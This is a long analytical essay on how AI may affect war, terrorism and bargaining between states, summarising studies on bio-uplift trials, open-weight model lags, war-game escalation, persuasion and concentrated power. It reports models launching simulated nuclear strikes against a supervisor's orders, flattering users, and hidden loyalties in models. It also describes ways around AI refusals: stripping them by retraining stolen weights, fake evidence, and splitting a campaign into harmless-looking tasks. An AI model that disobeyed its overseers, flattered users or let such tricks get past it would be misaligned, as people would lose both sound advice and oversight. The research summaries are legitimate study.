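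Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of invasion and hacking, rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender does not:

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
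|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Better tools therefore make the program more dangerous until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. Something similar can happen on a border, where an army leaves gaps until it is large enough to cover the whole length.

But the program becomes safer only if defenders invest as much as attackers and can repair what they find. A bank may do both, but a small hospital with old software may not. Repairs also take time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses in cryptography, need months to move their own systems to safer standards.

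The balance also depends on what the attacker wants. Kempkey and her colleagues note that cheap drones and sensors in Ukraine have made massed attacks with armoured vehicles ruinously expensive, which helps anyone defending territory. But drones can also hit homes and power stations far behind the front. Strong defences may therefore stop an attacker who wants territory but not one who wants revenge, who can hurt people without taking their land.

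### Demands from groups that cannot win

Cheap weapons let groups with no hope of winning a war make serious demands. Suppose, in the earlier model of revenge, that a small group could never take territory from a government but values the government's losses as highly as its own gains. The government would lose 0.1 in an attack, which is worth 0.1 to the group. If the group would lose 0.2 by attacking, it does better not to attack, even if it receives nothing.

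If cheaper weapons reduce the group's cost to 0.02, an attack is worth 0.08 to the group, so it will demand at least that much. The government would concede up to 0.1, so the two can still settle. But thirteen such groups would together demand more than the whole prize, and each concession would encourage other groups to arm. The government would probably prefer to deter them by threatening to retaliate, but it can only retaliate if it knows who attacked.

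### When nobody knows who attacked

As with the raids described earlier, the threat of retaliation deters attackers only if their victims are likely to identify them. If an attack gains the attacker 0.2 and the chance of identification is only one in ten, retaliation would have to inflict a loss of more than 2 to deter it. Victims who struggle to identify attackers therefore have a reason to threaten enormous punishments, which will fall on innocent people if the victims guess wrong.

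A government trying to identify its attacker will guess wrong more often as the number of suspects grows. Suppose investigators find evidence that certainly fits the attacker but has a 1 per cent chance of fitting any given innocent suspect. If there are nine equally likely suspects, one whom the evidence fits is guilty with a probability of 93 per cent. With a thousand suspects the probability is only 9 per cent, because the evidence will also fit about ten innocent ones. A careful government may then hold back, which removes the deterrent, while a vengeful one may attack the suspect it already hates.

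A third party can exploit this confusion. Suppose C cares about its own wealth minus half the average wealth of A and B. If A and B fight and each loses 0.1, the result is worth 0.05 to C. C would therefore stage an attack on A that looked like B's work if it cost 0.01, but not if it cost 0.08. In the valley, the religious movement could have started a war between two armies far stronger than itself by making each blame the other.

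AI could make such deceptions easier. Kempkey and her colleagues cite research suggesting that convincing fake video could create false provocations, hide who was responsible and leave leaders less time to decide. AI could also help investigators, for example by searching satellite images or checking where a video came from.

Some attackers want people to know who they are. Someone who punishes others to enforce a rule usually has to explain the rule, because people can't learn it from a disaster with no apparent cause. An attacker who only wants to weaken a rival does better to stay hidden, and so does one who hates his victims and doesn't care whether they understand why.

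### Intent and ability in Aum Shinrikyo

In June 1994 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult. Eight people eventually died. The police suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured. The cult remained free, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

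According to Bostrom, Aum sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It was motivated partly by a belief in the coming apocalypse, but in Matsumoto it also wanted to stop the judges from ruling against it, and in Tokyo it wanted to disrupt an expected police raid.

The cult's ability to cause a catastrophe was much more limited than its desire to. It had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but it never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Most governments with nuclear weapons have enormous destructive ability and little desire to use it. Judging the danger by ability or desire alone would therefore exaggerate it for most governments or most cults, respectively.

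It is hard to know how much a modern AI would have helped Aum. The cult already had educated members and access to scientific literature, so its failures suggest that practical skill and organisation mattered too. Kempkey and her colleagues point out that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals did not lead to a surge of sophisticated attacks. But a human expert can answer questions and help when something goes wrong, which a manual can't, though consulting one may expose the plot. An AI that didn't refuse could give similar help without another person learning of it, unless its developer monitored its use.

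### How far AI has spread ability

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed and 12 per cent of the others.

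The group with AI did better on almost all the intermediate steps. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it. The trial also provided the laboratory and supplies, so it is little evidence of whether a novice could set up such a project alone.

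The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and AI may already help more with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work is still an obstacle, though perhaps a shrinking one.

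Meanwhile AI has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at the institute Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of doctoral-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the average rate, work that cost a million dollars would cost about $5,900 two years later, but the decline tends to slow the longer ago a level of performance was first reached. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), so it does not measure how much cheaper planning an attack has become.

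Anyone with suitable hardware can also run *open-weight* models, which their developers publish for download. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer delay in hacking skills. On these figures, defenders have three to seven months to prepare between the time a new ability appears in the best public models and the time anyone can download a model that has it.

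Very few people have access to the strongest models, including the unreleased ones that Anthropic and OpenAI used to find the cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic says the two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards against using their models to attack widely used cryptography. These measures give defenders more time, but they also mean that two companies and the American government know something dangerous that most of the world does not.

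Open-weight models tend to spread ability, while withheld models tend to concentrate it. The difficulty of laboratory work slows the spread. Falling prices have both effects. A small group will be able to afford in two years what only a large company can afford today, but a government with a thousand times the group's budget will still be able to buy a thousand times as much. If one person could use a weapon to kill millions, the group's own ability matters, however far ahead the government is. Whether a great power could safely strike first depends more on the gap between it and its rivals. The dangers from small groups and from great powers can therefore grow at the same time.

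So far, the spread of the ability to cause damage has not clearly led to more harm. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Defenders may have used AI as effectively as attackers, or few of the people who gained the ability to attack may have wanted to. A few months without a rise in incidents are weak evidence about rare disasters.

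### Small wars and large ones

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and her colleagues examine all other conflicts, including civil wars, wars between smaller states, and wars in which great powers support opposing sides. They test the assumption that these conflicts pose much less catastrophic risk than wars between great powers, against the alternative that the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other. They consider whether smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, or increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism or from losing control of AI.

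Kempkey and her colleagues argue that smaller conflicts raise the risk of great-power war by drawing in rival patrons, damaging trust and serving as testing grounds for new weapons. The Cold War is strong evidence against this, because the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars and none led to direct war between them. Kempkey and her colleagues reply that the risk was high but leaders managed it successfully. Those leaders often had hours to decide, well-established ways of communicating and some distance from the groups they supported. AI could remove some of these protections by shortening the time for decisions or letting an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target.

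They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American missile warning systems from 1977 to 1984 as evidence that the risk was high. But most of these alarms had no obvious connection to wars between smaller powers, so the count is weak evidence of how dangerous those wars were.

The argument about terrorism is more convincing. Kempkey and her colleagues estimate the expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm each success does. They expect war zones mainly to raise the chance of success, because fighters there learn to use new weapons under real conditions. They think AI is likely to raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success. Hong's trial supports the emphasis on practice, since AI alone helped people without practical experience so little. But many armed groups depend on local people for money and recruits, and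 they would lose that support by killing indiscriminately.

The authors consider the link between conflict and losing control of AI their most speculative claim. Governments and armed groups at war may rush to deploy untested systems, give them more independence and struggle to notice or stop misbehavior. But they may also prefer reliable systems, because a failure in battle could be disastrous.

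Kempkey and her colleagues conclude that the evidence on great-power war and terrorism gives little support to the assumption that smaller conflicts matter much less. That conclusion is stronger than their method supports. They express confidence about the direction of each effect but not its size, and they do not estimate the risk of great-power war. If smaller conflicts raised the yearly chance of a great-power war from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, they would be right about the direction of the effect, but the assumption they reject would also be right on this point. They do give good reasons to study the question, particularly if powerful AI reaches the people who fight small wars.

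## Whether AI advisers calm or inflame their users

The parties in the valley asked their AIs how to win, and none asked whether to fight. According to one hopeful argument, good advice would make such wars rare. If a war would ruin everyone, each party would prefer some peaceful settlement. Each would also have an adviser good enough to see this and find the settlement, so they would all accept it.

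The argument assumes that owners will believe unwelcome advice, that a settlement can give them what they want, and that they can trust the other side to keep to it, but a cleverer adviser does not guarantee any of these.

### What advice can repair

Advice is most useful when the parties misjudge their chances. When A and B put their own chances of winning at 0.6 and 0.7, they could not agree because their combined overconfidence of 0.3 exceeded the 0.2 they would together lose by fighting. Even if advisers only halved the overconfidence, to 0.15, there would again be divisions that both sides preferred to war.

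Advisers could also find deals that angry people overlook. For example, the avenger who wanted more land than B would give up accepted less land once the terms included a trial of B's officers. An adviser could also have told the Russian foreign minister in July 1914 that his warning sounded exactly like a bluff.

But A's adviser doesn't know B's secrets, and B's adviser will help B keep them. When A did not know how much B minded fighting, A's best demand carried a 40 per cent risk of war, and an excellent adviser that served only A would have recommended that demand. Such an adviser might also recommend a preventive war, as in the case of the province.

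Information does not change a settled wish. If A wants B to suffer whatever the harm to A, an adviser can tell A how great that harm would be, but A may already know. The adviser might still talk A out of the wish or encourage it, so much depends on how AI advisers behave in practice.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have studied this mainly with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play the leaders of eight imaginary nations for fourteen simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first and built up their armed forces, even in a scenario that began without any conflict.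 In that scenario, GPT-4 never used violence. About 2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were violent and another 0.2 per cent were nuclear, or roughly one nuclear action per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions 7 per cent of the time.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate the players' discussion or just to state the players' decisions.

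Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve newer ones that found similar results. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and models even launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

However, users can change such behaviour with a short instruction. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera's game with a small model that had little safety training. Adding fewer than fifty words that told the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear actions to zero. They tested only one model. An owner who wanted a confrontation could presumably use a similar instruction to make a model escalate.

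The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes fought less fiercely, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

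Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games set to end on a fixed turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six matches out of eight. Payne suggests that training had given it a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

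But the rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Territory moved to whichever side took the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so both players had a k of 1 in the bargaining model, and no deal could leave both better off. The game is therefore good evidence of how these models act for a leader who cares only about winning, but much weaker evidence of what they would advise a government whose cities could be destroyed.

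*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports this reading. It put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, varied the wording and the country in charge, and collected about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's games with deadlines lasted about eleven turns on average, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of them. If it had a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn, it would do so in about one game in five.

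However, the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or attack and sometimes something milder. A leader who wanted support for a threat could often get it by asking again. The models also recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

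Multiple-choice questions may also prevent models from giving their most useful advice. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The study has no human experts' answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a government would get more warlike advice from these models than from its own officials. Both studies also used weaker models than the best available in late 2026.

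### When people ignore advice or trust it too much

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. People also sometimes trust machines too much. The paper cites research suggesting that they do this more when the machines are nearly always right.

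Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to over-trust the algorithm than similar members of the public in nine countries. That is encouraging, but they were answering a survey and were in no danger, and most people who decide whether to go to war have not had the cadets' training.

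### Flattery and mediation

An adviser may also tell people what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), partly by having people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with an AI. People who used a flattering model were less willing to make amends than people who used a less flattering one. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet people rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, which gives companies a reason to sell flattering models.

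In a dispute between states, a little flattery would be enough to do harm. Suppose states A and B judge their chances of winning correctly and would each lose 0.1 by fighting. If flattery raised each state's estimate of its own chances by 0.1, their bargaining range would disappear.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they later did. Models also do not always flatter their users. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a company's vice-president on where to invest. When he proposed putting more money into a choice that had turned out badly, the model never supported him in 500 trials. A similar adviser might warn a leader against sending more soldiers into a failing war merely because so many had already died, but the leader could replace it with one he liked better.

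AI can also work for both sides at once. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues trained an AI mediator for small groups discussing political questions. It used each member's opinion to write a statement that it predicted the group would support, then revised the statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The successful statements included the minority's objections while still reflecting the majority's view. But the participants were members of the British public, who did not have to give anything up and had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas governments would exaggerate their demands to a mediator.

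Later work suggests that a machine has another advantage as a go-between. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed the message came from AI. However, Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much democratic respect they showed their opponents.

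### Persuading the public to fight

AI could also help leaders persuade voters to support a war. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 conversations. In most of them, AI or human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policies. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters matched the AI only after they were coached and the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

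*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could substantially strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. The increase in belief was much smaller when the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, and later corrections reversed it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. A government might use a model's persuasive ability to spread stories of an invented atrocity. It could remove such refusals from its own model, though it could not as easily prevent corrections from abroad.

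However, few people would choose to debate a propagandist. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots secretly argued against their users' views on an economic policy whenever it came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21. On these figures, a government that secretly controlled everyone's chatbot could raise support for a war by 1 point, or by about 2 points if it instead got a tenth of voters to have an openly persuasive conversation.

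That might decide a close vote, but it would not turn a peaceful country into a warlike one. The result may not hold after a massacre, when people talk about little else and a hidden persuader has many more chances to influence them. But openness seems to protect people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling users a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, made it less persuasive on all 60 issues tested. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026) found no evidence outside experiments of the persuasive power that the studies had measured.

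AI may also be better at weakening people's convictions than strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but finds no evidence that AI could make them more confident. This effect could calm people who are sure they want war, but it could equally weaken other people's opposition to it.

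A leader is more exposed to AI persuasion than most voters, because he may ask his AI every day whether to fight. He has chosen to have these conversations, and they are open ones, the kind that moved opinion most. Whoever trained or instructed his AI could therefore have more influence over a war than someone who controlled the whole country's chatbots.

### Handing decisions to AI agents

Some owners will let AI agents act for them, which could make conflicts much faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, the American military used an AI system called Maven to give commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. People still made the decisions, but if agents on both sides made them, a feud could escalate too quickly for anyone to stop it. Eight weekly rounds of reprisals would give leaders two months to talk, while eight rounds at five-minute intervals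 would give them forty minutes.

Agents that act more often also have more accidents. In Payne's game, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident. At 10 per cent, ten such actions would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Payne invented these odds, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agents would fail. Hammond and colleagues say that AI's growing ability to attack other computer systems, including other AIs, could make this form of conflict cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect.

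Agents might also settle disputes that their owners could not. Two governments could put their agents on the same sealed computer, let them compare military secrets, and allow nothing out except a proposed division of whatever is in dispute. Neither side would have to guess how strong the other was, although the terms would reveal something about that strength. Both would have to trust the computer, and each would need a way to check that the other had not given its agent false plans.

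Promises are harder to guarantee. In the province example, A attacked because it could not trust B to share the revenue later. Suppose an agent controlled the revenue and paid A all of it in the first period and 0.49 in each of the next four, whatever B ordered. A would receive 2.96 and B 2.04, slightly more than either could expect from war. But once B had grown, it could expect 2.75 from attacking A, so the agent would also have to control B's army. An AI that always obeyed B could not provide this guarantee, because B could tell it to stop.

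An agent that B could not stop would also be dangerous. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. Automatic retaliation might deter an attacker who knew about it, but it could also follow a false alarm, and neither government could call it off.

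## What could prevent such conflicts, and at what cost

Automatic retaliation is a last resort. Governments can also act earlier, most simply by keeping powerful AI away from most of the people who might misuse it.

### Keeping the number of owners small

Non-proliferation reduces the number of parties who could start a war, whatever their motives. It has worked better for nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only about nine do. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

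The strongest AI models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, so governments can try to control who gets them. The United States restricts their sale to China. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again and extended them to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy with a licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may delay China considerably, but they also give it a strong reason to stop depending on American chips.

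Smugglers can get round such controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes angry hearings in Congress about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known about it.

Even perfect controls would only delay most groups. Suppose a group could never spend more than a thousandth of what the leading companies spend. If the cost of a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of 13 each year, the average rate Roodman and Bye estimate, the group could afford today's best performance in about 2.7 years.

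A thief could avoid the wait by stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a thief with the weights is effectively in the designers' position and can retrain the model to serve his own aims. They also note that the CIA, the National Security Agency, Google and Microsoft have had severe security breaches despite spending heavily on protection. Better security also can't prevent the misuse of weights that a developer publishes on purpose.

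### The danger of concentrated power

When fewer people control powerful AI, each of them can do more to everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on alignment faces a dilemma, because an AGI with its own goals might take over, while one that faithfully serves its owners could let them take over. They also doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. They see the same trade-off in publishing a model's weights, which lets more people misuse the model but prevents a few from having it to themselves.

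Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *Liberty by Design* argues that fully automated armed forces would remove the protection that such refusals provide, and that automated institutions would have no employees to refuse or report illegal orders. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could make AI workers loyal to them personally. Developers could also hide such loyalties inside models that other people use.

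Adding owners of powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophe but lowers the risk of tyranny. Suppose, as before, that each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Suppose also that a single owner has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant within ten years, and that each additional owner halves the chance of tyranny.

| Owners | Catastrophe within ten years | Tyranny within ten years | Sum |
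|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 9 | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 0% | 63% |

If catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad, about five owners would be safest. That answer is based on invented numbers and would change with them. For example, if each owner were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, two would be safest. If owners could easily conspire, adding more of them would do less to prevent tyranny.

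A country can also guard against a tyrant without creating more rival powers, by requiring several people to approve any drastic use of its AI. If three officials each had a 10 per cent chance of approving a reckless attack, and each decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be one in a thousand. This protection would disappear if the leader could appoint three officials who always agreed with him.

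### Better defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a less centralised remedy in a 2023 essay. He wants people to develop protective technologies, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, faster than technologies that help attackers. This *defensive acceleration* has the advantage that people can start without their rivals' consent and without giving anyone control over everyone else.

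Defences work mainly by making attacks fail. In the earlier quarrel over norms, A attacked because its chance of success (0.6) times its dislike of B's practice (0.3) was 0.18, more than its loss from fighting (0.10). If B's defences reduce A's chance of success to 0.2, the product falls to 0.06 and A tolerates the practice. But A may also have better defences, and if they reduce its loss from fighting to 0.05, which is less than 0.06, A attacks.

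American and Soviet leaders similarly worried that a country with a good enough missile shield might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences. Buterin's vaccines raise this problem much less than missile shields do, though a country that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease at less risk to itself.

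The most serious objection is that some attacks may have no good defence. Nobody knows how to protect a large country reliably against a full nuclear attack, and a new disease could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* concedes that there may not be much anyone can do if attack has the advantage. The commenter hopes that better inspection methods would let states prove that what they are building is purely defensive, so they could arm themselves without frightening their neighbours.

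The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) is more optimistic in *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI could prevent anyone from making the organism by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere. He admits that intervention on this scale suggests "dystopian prospects". It would also require a monitor with access to every laboratory, so it would lose much of what makes defensive acceleration attractive. The monitor would need oversight, and rival states would have to agree on who should provide it.

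### AI that refuses to help an attacker

If AI replaced soldiers, it could also refuse orders as soldiers can, and a refusal could stop an attack whatever the attacker's motive. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which instructs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. However, the constitution covers only the company's main, generally available models, and some specialised models may not fully fit it.

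Somebody has to decide what counts as aggression. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI aligned with one group may ignore everyone else's interests. In principle, developers could align it with everyone whose interests matter. But that would include all the parties in the valley, who would still disagree about who was the aggressor. An AI might therefore do best to enforce a few rules that most people accept, such as a ban on killing civilians, and leave the quarrel to its users.

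Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI obedient because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, customers will pay more for an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI to let people correct it, in case its training has gone wrong, but an AI that accepts every correction will also let a government remove its objections to war. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI that firmly wanted to resist misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But it would be just as hard to correct if its judgement were bad.

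One-sided restraint need not lead to disaster, even if A keeps its AI's refusals while a rival cheaply removes its own and seems to gain an advantage. In the earlier example of a pre-emptive attack, A demanded at least 0.65 of the prize because it could gain by striking first, and B would concede no more than 0.55. Suppose A's AI will defend A but will never strike first, and B knows this. If B attacks, A can expect only 0.45, so A will now accept that much. B will still concede up to 0.55, so the two can agree.

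A loses bargaining power, but its restraint makes peace possible. This works only if B believes the restraint is real, which B has little reason to do if A could remove it in an afternoon. A's AI must also be willing to defend A, because an AI that refused to fight at all would leave A defenseless against B.

A leader might also deceive an AI he could not retrain. He could show it fake evidence that the enemy had struck first, and it might then plan an attack as if it were a defence. He could also divide a campaign into harmless-looking tasks. Human soldiers can be fooled in the same ways, but they can at least see whom they are shooting at.

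### Making peace worth more

Unlike these remedies, a vast increase in resources could give the parties a new reason to want peace. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them would come to seem foolish, because everyone could become enormously better off by cooperating. "Paretotopian" futures, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, are those in which almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off. In a 2024 essay with the same title, Drexler explains that getting a substantial share at all would matter much more than whether it was half of the new total or 90 per cent.

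Suppose A and B have equal wealth, and each values every doubling of its own wealth equally, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. They can share the growth that AI will bring, or A can try to seize 90 per cent of the new total. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and both keep their current wealth. A risks little by trying when the growth would be small, but when it would be vast, A should try only if it is almost certain to succeed.

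The result changes if A cares about rank. Suppose A also subtracts k times the value of B's gains, measured in the same way:

| k | Lowest chance of success at which A tries, if wealth grows by half | The same, if wealth grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 71% |
| 1 | Any chance | Any chance |

Vast wealth therefore makes A much more cautious if A is moderately competitive, but makes no difference if A cares only about being ahead. Drexler concedes that people's concern with rank limits his argument, although he thinks plenty for everyone would help somewhat. He sees a more serious problem in the value people place on power over others. His argument also applies poorly to revenge, since a grieving relative who becomes a thousand times richer may still want the officers to suffer.

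How people measure rank matters too. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* suggests that unequal gains may be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing very fast. In its example, Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1. If both became a thousand times richer, Alice would still have twice as much as Bob, but the gap between them would grow from 1 to 1,000. Bob might not mind if he thinks about the ratio, but if he thinks about the gap, growth has made his position much worse.

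Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* assigns payoffs to the choices of two powerful states. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, either might end up anywhere from losing 100 to gaining 100. Drexler thinks informed states that were confident in each other would cooperate. However, with these payoffs each state would still gain 5 by trying to dominate a rival that cooperated, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

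Because that gain is small, cheating is easy to deter. If a state that catches its rival cheating joins the arms race, which is worth 0 to each on average, a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat would be enough to make cheating unattractive. But Drexler admits in a footnote that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If those joys doubled the value of dominance to 200, the chance of catching a cheat would have to be more than 52 per cent.

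Drexler's main answer is strong defences on both sides, which would make dominance unattainable. He suggests that the first state to see this should press the other to join it in building them, mostly by warning of the dangers of continuing the race. But a state may see pressure from its main rival only as a threat.

### Agreements and the nuclear precedent

States are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check whether the others are complying. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a possible war between AIs and people, and recommends measuring AI's abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. Both would also make war between people less likely, because rivals who could measure each other's AI would disagree less about who would win, and limits on growth would prevent sudden shifts in power.

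Inspections do not have to be perfect. If B were certain to break a promise not to grow, inspectors would have to stop it more than two times in three, like the saboteurs in the province example. If B would cheat only half the time, catching it one time in three would be enough. If B were certain to cheat and success would leave A with no chance of winning a later war, inspectors would have to stop it about five times in six. The more decisive the advantage from AGI, the better the inspections would need to be.

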